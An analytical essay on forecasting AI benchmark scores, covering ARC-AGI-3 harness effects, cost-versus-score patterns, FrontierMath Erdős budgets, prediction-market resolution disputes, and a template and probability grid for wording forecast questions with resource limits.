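ARC Prize changed its test instructions while the scores were rising. It originally told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Most models responded by writing down their thoughts, but GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, which left them without notes for the next turn. From Opus 4.8 onwards, ARC Prize explicitly invited models to leave notes for themselves.

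ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, because retesting them would have cost about \$40,000. This probably matters little for the March record, since Opus 4.6 didn't have the problem. It matters more for comparisons between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5, and some of that gain may have come from the new instructions.

The larger change came in September, when ARC Prize began to report two kinds of result separately. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it can use its developer's own memory features. A forecaster in March could not have known about the Provider Adapter category, since ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard wouldn't use a harness.

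### What memory was worth

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 full frames.

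OpenAI used two settings, retained reasoning and summaries of old messages (called compaction), so that the model no longer had to start from scratch before each move. With both settings, the model spent less time thinking before each move, which cut output tokens to a sixth, and its score on the public games almost tripled.

OpenAI's result is not directly comparable with most official scores, because the company tested on the public games and those scores are for the semi-private ones.

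| System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores are for different games. If the two settings raised the logit of Sol's semi-private score by as much as they did on the public games, that score would rise from 7.8% to about 26%. This is slightly below Opus 5's score, which better memory might also have raised.

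It is also unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, and both Sol and Opus 4.8 scored higher on them, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. If they are harder for newer models, the estimate of 26% could be too low. An entrant in this year's prize contest also told ARC Prize that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the contest leaderboard, which is another reason not to mix results from the two sets.

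Chollet's response to OpenAI was fairly sympathetic. He objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers tolerable if the settings and costs are reported. People also disputed whether Anthropic's models had already benefited from features missing from the older OpenAI interface that ARC Prize used. If they had, the jump from Sol to Opus 5 in July was partly due to the difference in interfaces.

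Astra's two scores are the cleanest evidence of the harness effect because ARC Prize ran the same model on the same games. At maximum reasoning effort, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. The gain was much larger than Sol's on the logit scale, so a forecaster couldn't have adjusted for the harness by adding a fixed amount on that scale.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. There should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the score probably depended more on compaction or on what Astra wrote in its visible replies.

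The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, though many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, used Astra's 99.9%. The harness also explains why the July 24 forecast for September could be almost right while the forecast date for 85% was a month late. The first score above that threshold came from different conditions than the past scores.

Other developers may have passed 85% earlier. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Nvidia presumably used the public games, because the others are hidden. If so, the result wouldn't have counted for the official leaderboard.

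### When better play costs less

ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and its higher scores cost less than its lower ones. A forecaster might expect the opposite, on the assumption that a model has to think for longer to score higher.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | \$48,090 | 98.4% | \$19,285 |
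| High | 54.8% | \$40,705 | 99.9% | \$18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | \$37,317 | 98.4% | \$18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | \$26,098 | 98.6% | \$17,332 |

With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. The cost of a game is roughly the number of actions multiplied by the cost of each action. More reasoning makes an action more expensive, but it also helps the model finish in fewer actions. If the cost per action doubles and the number of actions falls to a third, the game costs a third less.

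The Provider Adapter similarly reduced costs. TNW reports that, on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The ARC-AGI-3 results undermine a forecast that assumes the score rises with cost. In July, a forecaster could have drawn a line through Opus 4.8's 1.5% for about \$10,000 and Sol's 7.8% for about \$20,000. With score on a logit scale and cost on a logarithmic scale, that line reaches 85% at about \$110,000. Two months later, Astra scored 99.9% for less than Sol's run had cost.

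Fitting a curve to Astra's own results is no better. On a line through its medium and maximum results with the Standard harness, the score rises as the cost falls, reaching 85% at about \$12,000, but spending less doesn't itself improve the score. A forecaster can choose a model, a harness and a reasoning level, but can't choose the cost directly, because it depends partly on how well the model plays.

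Cost may first rise with a model's ability and then fall. A weak model gets stuck on an early level, so there is no cost for the later ones. A somewhat better model reaches those levels but plays them inefficiently, and a strong one finishes the game quickly. The costs of Opus 4.8, Sol and Astra fit this pattern, although their token prices differ. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's.

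ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, so taking fewer actions can't save much more money. Any further large fall in cost would have to come from using fewer tokens per action or from cheaper tokens.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about \$342 a game. Human testers received \$115 to \$140 for a session of about nine games, plus \$5 for each game they solved, which comes to roughly \$13 to \$21 a game. Astra therefore cost about 17 to 27 times as much per game as a person.

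Every Astra run in the table also exceeded ARC Prize's stated limit of \$10,000, as did Sol's. Someone who took the limit literally in March would have excluded both models and could have forecast a later date for reaching 85%.

### Better reasoning or practice at the format

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Its recordings show the model translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before. Opus 5 also solved five public games that no earlier model had beaten, four of them at least as efficiently as humans. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar games.

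The other explanation is that companies trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a company could generate many similar games and train on them, which would raise its score without improving the model at anything else. ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data to check for this, though it can refuse to use a harness with built-in strategies.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that type of game, though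 his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual puzzle could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. So they mostly disagree about how much of the improvement carries over to other puzzles.

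The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have targeted the benchmark because it developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC Prize had already released three preview games in July 2025, and models from the following spring still scored below 1%. Knowing the format wasn't enough to score well, though the full release in March 2026 gave companies more games to study and a stronger reason to practise.

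Astra's 96.7% with no reasoning effort also has two possible explanations. The model may have learned how such games work during training, or it may have reasoned in its visible replies. Telling these apart would require the transcripts of those games.

A more informative test would use new hidden games with a different interface and unfamiliar combinations of rules. Researchers could run it on models from before and after the summer of 2026, all with the same memory features. Better general reasoning would be the likelier explanation if the newer models' lead stayed about as large as on ARC-AGI-3, while practice with the format would be likelier if most of the lead disappeared. Running Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with modern memory features on the existing games would isolate the effect of the harness. Details of what companies trained their models on would be even more direct evidence.

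The cause of the rise affects how far forecasters can reuse the ARC-AGI-3 curve. If general reasoning caused it, scores on the next benchmark may start well above zero, because that ability will carry over. If practice caused it, scores may start near zero again and stay there until companies have trained for the new format. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, and the first scores on it from models that have saturated ARC-AGI-3 will be useful evidence.

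## How to word a forecast that includes a resource limit

Two similar questions about ARC-AGI-1 resolved in opposite ways after the o3 preview's result. Metaculus had asked by what year an AI would score at least 85%, with no limit on cost, and resolved the question to December 20, 2024, the day ARC Prize announced the result. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had created Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* and said he would apply a limit "roughly in line with" the \$10,000 that ARC Prize allowed for running a system. His market resolved "no" for the end of 2024 because the run that passed 85% had cost far more than that.

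The result was close. Greenblatt's market covered the 400 public tasks, and o3 scored 82.8% on those at its cheaper setting. ARC Prize originally put the cost of that run at \$6,677, well within the limit. In a comment on Manifold, one trader regretted betting before reading the full terms.

If the cheaper run had scored 2.2 points higher, the answer would have depended on which price list was used. ARC Prize now gives a cost of \$66,772 for the same run, apparently at the rate for o1-pro. At the newer o3-pro rate, it would be about \$8,900. The run was nearly seven times over the limit at \$66,772 but within it at the other two prices. Greenblatt had warned that he wasn't sure how to treat private models with no known price, and the o3 preview was one.

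GPT-5.2 Pro probably met the market's next deadline, the start of 2026, with three weeks to spare. It scored 90.5% on the semi-private tasks in December 2025, and at \$11.64 a task, the 400 public tasks would have cost about \$4,700. The cost limit may therefore have moved the answer by almost a year.

### When the rules change after a question opens

Several markets used ARC Prize's grand prize as a stand-in for a score of 85%. That stopped working in 2026, when ARC Prize separated the two. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* in March, shortly before the contest opened, the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was, because ARC Prize planned no further official contests on ARC-AGI-2. The first entry to reach 85% would earn a separate bonus of \$200,000.

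By June, ARC Prize had changed the terms again. The grand prize of \$275,000 now goes to the best write-up of a solution, judged on six equally weighted criteria, and the bonus for scoring 85% is \$150,000. The grand prize winner may therefore score far below 85%.

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% in June. Its main rule requires a score of 85%, but under another clause, if the threshold changes, the market resolves "yes" when whichever prize is labelled the grand prize is paid or promised. Read literally, that clause makes a "yes" very likely once ARC Prize announces its winners in December. The main rule and the market's description of a \$1 million prize are reasons not to resolve it that way.

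Suppose a trader is sure that ARC Prize will award the grand prize but sees only a 5% chance of an 85% score. That trader would consider 45% a fair price only if they also saw a 42% chance that the market's creator will follow the label. The price would then mostly reflect how people read the rules. A bot that bet "no" in the spring put the chance of a "yes" at 12%. It based this estimate on the 61-point gap between the best contest score and 85%, and didn't mention the clause.

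Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* was meant to avoid this problem by keeping the bar at 85% on the private set even if ARC Prize changed its requirements. But ARC Prize changed the tasks, moving the 2025 contest to the harder ARC-AGI-2. "v1, 2024 dataset" was later added to the market's title, which tied it to tasks the contest no longer used. The market gave a 49% chance in December 2024 and still showed 7% in February 2026, although nobody won the grand prize in 2025, according to ARC Prize.

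A promise to use the original rules can also be impossible to keep. ARC Prize changed the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, after people had placed bets on a Manifold market about the benchmark. The market's creator would have preferred to use the old rule, but switched to the new one because ARC Prize doesn't publish the data needed to recalculate scores on the hidden games. ARC Prize estimated that the change added only about half a point to scores, but a bigger change could have determined the market's outcome.

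### Limits in dollars

A limit in dollars per task is easy to compare across benchmarks, but it depends on whose prices apply and when. ARC Prize uses the public price per million tokens, not the provider's cost of running the model. The public price is a good choice for a forecast because anyone can check it. The question should still specify the date of the prices and whether discounts count, such as lower rates for text that the provider has already processed and stored.

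A dollar limit can also apply to the average cost per task or to each task separately. If the limit is an average of \$5 a task, a system can spend 50 cents on easy puzzles and \$50 on a few hard ones. It would have to give up on those hard puzzles if every task were capped at \$5. The ARC-AGI costs in earlier sections are averages.

Contest rules sometimes imply more than one cost limit. For the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues made the grand prize conditional on a cost of about \$2.50 a task, but the computing time available to each entry was worth about 42 cents a task. A forecaster who copied the \$2.50 figure would have allowed about six times as much spending per task as the contest did.

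A fixed spending limit per run allows more money per task when the test has fewer tasks. ARC Prize's \$10,000 limit allows \$25 a task on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the leaderboard used 100 semi-private tasks by December 2024. The same limit therefore allowed \$100 a task. On the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, it allows \$182 a game.

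The \$10,000 limit also partly reflected who pays for testing. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the foundation would repay up to \$2,500 of the cost of verifying a new high score. Entrants had to cover the rest, which gave them a reason to make their programs cheaper to run. ARC Prize has since exceeded its limit in its tests of Astra, so a forecast should state a dollar amount instead of referring to the official limit.

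A limit per run doesn't cap total spending either. The eight Astra runs in the previous section, at four reasoning levels with two harnesses, cost about \$226,000 altogether. If the best run counts, the question should specify how many runs a system may have.

### Limits on time, tokens, attempts and training

A limit on hardware and hours doesn't change with prices, but it has to cover every machine used. ARC Prize gives outside entries 12 hours in a Kaggle notebook, and the notebook can send work to rented computers elsewhere. The time limit therefore does little to restrict total computing, which is limited mainly by the \$10,000 cap.

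Some benchmarks limit more than one resource. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes ResearchGym, in which AI agents do machine-learning research with \$10 of paid model use and 12 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Without the spending limit, an agent could buy almost unlimited help from commercial models.

A token limit also stays the same when prices change, but it counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. Hugging Face gives prices of \$75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A token limit therefore works better for comparing settings of one model than as a single budget for every company.

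"Attempt" can mean an answer that a system submits or one that it generates before submitting. ARC-AGI-1 allows two submitted answers per test grid, but the o3 preview generated 1,024 candidate answers for each task at its expensive setting. A question with a limit of two attempts would have allowed that run, at \$4,560 a task, unless it counted generated answers as attempts.

The wording should also make clear whether one success is enough. Hugging Face cites a result on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure required consistency over eight runs. A forecaster who doesn't specify the number of runs could be predicting either figure.

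Thinking doesn't count as an action on ARC-AGI-3, so a limit on actions there wouldn't cap the bill.

Training compute is the hardest resource to limit. ARC Prize lets entrants use models trained with any amount of compute or money. Companies rarely disclose how much they used, so a question that caps training compute would often be impossible to settle. If a question caps only running costs, companies can spend more on training to make answers cheaper. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi similarly objects that a quoted cost of \$2,000 for a mathematical result leaves out model development and failed attempts.

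### Failed calls, grading and missing prices

Errors are common enough to affect whether a run stays within budget. Hugging Face reports that on two science benchmarks, SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents almost never completed a run without a failed tool call. Problems with the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on CORE-Bench and AssistantBench. Suppose a run costs \$9,000, plus \$1,500 for repeating requests that timed out. The result meets a \$10,000 limit only if the limit excludes the cost of repeated requests.

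ARC Prize says in its testing policy that timeouts and retries sometimes prevent it from publishing a result, but it doesn't say whether their cost counts. A reasonable rule is to count the cost of the system's own mistakes, including failed tool calls, but not the cost of outages. If an outage ends an attempt, the tester should discard it and start a new one with the full budget.

Grading can also be expensive. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, Hugging Face puts the cost of an attempt with OpenAI's o1 at \$400 a paper. Grading adds \$66 a paper with a small model as the judge and about \$830 with o1. If a limit of \$500 a paper includes grading, the agent is within budget with the small judge but over it with o1. It makes more sense to leave grading out of the limit, because the agent doesn't choose its judge.

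The question needs a rule for models with no public price. It could use the price on the day the model goes on sale, if that is within six months of the test, and exclude the result otherwise. This rule would have excluded the o3 preview because OpenAI never sold it. The tester also needs a temporary price to know when to stop the run, which caused trouble on a new mathematics benchmark in 2026.

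### A benchmark with a built-in budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures from the collected problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, and each attempt ends after \$300 of spending or 72 hours of work, whichever comes first.

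Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one for \$218 in 15 hours and the other for \$247 in 16 hours. Its other attempts ended when they reached the spending limit, so the time limit made no difference.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at an estimated \$300 had cost \$545 to \$572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs from the token counts and removed a third solution, which had cost \$405.

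This correction worked only because the temporary price was too low. An attempt that failed with \$545 would also have failed with \$300. If the price had been too high, attempts would have ended early and nobody would know what they could have achieved with the rest of the money, so a tester who has to guess a price should guess low. The correction still isn't perfect, because Astra could see its supposed remaining budget, which was about \$140 when it had really spent \$300. It might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

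The overspending also shows what Astra would have scored with other limits. Assuming it worked in the same way, the same run would have produced no solutions with a limit of \$200 and three with a limit of \$500. Chance also affects the score when costs are so close to the limit. In repeated attempts, some with different budgets and settings, the six solutions to problem 74 cost from \$47 to \$271, and four of them cost less than \$200. Two of the four solutions to problem 126 also cost less than \$200.

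Across all these attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the official run at about \$20,000 and the total cost at over \$220,000. The total works out to about \$44,000 per conjecture solved, although the most expensive successful attempt cost only \$1,384. Most of the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. Epoch AI leaves the three extra conjectures out of Astra's score.

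By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had solved many of them at once in a release of more than 700 proofs. A question about how many AI would solve in 2026 could therefore resolve at two, five or as many as 17, depending on whose attempts count and how much they may cost.

Later models may learn the published proofs in training. To keep comparisons fair, testers can drop conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, but this changes the score. Suppose a new model solves 13 conjectures, ten of which are among the 17 already solved. It scores 19% on all 68 conjectures and 6% on the remaining 51. Forecasters who predict a percentage therefore have to state which set they mean.

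### A template for the question

A forecaster can cover most of these problems by filling in the blanks in the following question:

> Will any [type of system] score at least [threshold] on [benchmark version and task set], for no more than [limit] at [prices and date], with [harness and tools], according to [verifier], by [deadline]? If the benchmark changes, [what happens].

The next table fills in the template as someone might have done on December 15, 2025, a few days after GPT-5.2 came out.

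| Blank | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Any model on public sale |
| Task set and version | The semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 |
| Threshold | 85.0%, with no rounding up to it |
| Limit | An average of \$5 a task in a single run, including the model's failed calls but not outages |
| Prices and date | Public prices, without discounts, on the day the model goes on sale |
| Harness and tools | ARC Prize's usual test, with no tools |
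| Verifier | ARC Prize, for both the score and the cost |
| Deadline | On sale by June 30, 2026, with a verified result by July 30 |
| If the benchmark changes | Use the rules of December 15, 2025, if ARC Prize still publishes scores under them; otherwise cancel the question |

The note on rounding matters because Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. Rounding that score to 85% would have made it a success 70 days before GPT-5.5.

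The question has to name the task set as well as the benchmark, because scores can vary widely between sets. ARC Prize found that icecuber, the program that won a 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on the semi-private ones.

The harness is harder to define. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* opened without saying whether a model could use software built by outsiders. When the creator leaned towards excluding such software, one trader objected that nobody could define it objectively. Another suggested accepting any result on ARC Prize's leaderboard. That rule is simple, but the leaderboard now has results from two harnesses.

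Chollet's test would work as a definition. It requires a setting to be open to every customer and not built for the benchmark, so it would allow OpenAI's memory features. If the forecast is about a minimal harness, the question should name that harness instead. The harness can also affect the cost. Hugging Face cites tests in which costs for identical tasks differed by a factor of up to 33 between agent setups.

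ARC Prize is a good verifier, but it chooses which models to test, so it may never test one that would qualify. It accepts outside entries on ARC-AGI-2 only if their public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. It also doesn't always report a cost, and it gave none for Gemini 3.8 Flash's ARC-AGI-2 score, so that score couldn't settle a question that includes a budget.

Relying on press reports for cost figures is risky. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* multiplied the \$200 a task for o3's cheaper setting by 172 and gave the result as \$3,400 instead of \$34,400.

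The deadline in the example has two dates because ARC Prize may publish a result up to 30 days after a model's release. A model released on June 20 could otherwise miss the deadline because of the wait for verification. Greenblatt handled this by using the date when somebody first reported the method, even if they submitted it much later.

### A grid of probabilities

A forecaster can ask the same question for several budgets and deadlines and put the answers in a grid. One simple way to fill it in is to estimate the median wait for each budget, which is the time by which success is as likely as not. If the chance of success stays the same from month to month, then

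probability = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ m)

Here t is the number of months until the deadline and m is the median wait in months. With a median wait of four months, the probability is 50% after four months and 75% after eight.

In mid-December 2025, trend lines through the ARC-AGI-2 scores reached 85% in either February or July 2026, depending on which scores the forecaster used. For a generous budget of \$50 a task, we can use a median wait of four months, which is roughly in the middle. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring about 75% had fallen by a factor of about 80 in a year. If we round this to 100 and assume the same rate for ARC-AGI-2, each tenfold cut in the budget adds six months to the median wait, making it 10 months for \$5 and 16 months for 50 cents.

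| Deadline | \$0.50 a task | \$5 a task | \$50 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2026 | 14% | 22% | 45% |
| June 30, 2026 | 25% | 36% | 68% |
| December 31, 2026 | 42% | 58% | 89% |

The probabilities should never fall from left to right or from top to bottom, because a larger budget or a later deadline can't lower the best score. This is true even on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's better runs cost less, because the budget is a maximum that the system doesn't have to spend. The rule applies only if the rest of the wording is the same for every cell.

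If market prices break this rule, traders can make a risk-free profit. Suppose a "yes" share for June costs 0.40 mana with the \$5 budget but 0.36 with the \$50 budget. A trader can buy the \$50 "yes" share for 0.36 and the \$5 "no" share for 0.60, spending 0.96 in total. If a system succeeds for \$5 or less, the "yes" share pays one mana. If no system succeeds within either budget, the "no" share pays one mana. If the cheapest success costs between \$5 and \$50, both shares pay.

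The rule also helps when a forecaster revises one cell. A forecaster who raised the June probability for \$5 from 36% to 70% would also have to raise the June probability for \$50 and the December probability for \$5 to at least 70%.

The differences between cells are also forecasts. The June row implies a 32% chance that some system would have reached 85% for \$50 or less by then, but that no system would have done so for \$5 or less. A forecaster who thinks 32% is too high should move the probabilities for the two limits closer together.

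Both of those June cells resolved as "yes" in April, when GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at \$1.87 a task. Under the Brier rule, the 36% forecast for \$5 gets a penalty of 0.64², or 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The 68% forecast for \$50 gets a penalty of 0.10.

The forecaster got the timing of the first success almost right, since the median date for \$50 was eight days before GPT-5.5's release, but wrongly expected a long wait between an expensive success and a cheap one. If the forecaster had assumed that cutting the budget tenfold would add one month instead of six, the June forecast for \$5 would have been 59% and its penalty 0.17.

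No system had a verified score of 85% by March 31, so the forecasts for that date get penalties of 0.20 at \$50, 0.05 at \$5 and 0.02 at 50 cents. These forecasts shouldn't count as three separate successes or failures, because one cheap enough model in March would have changed all three answers.
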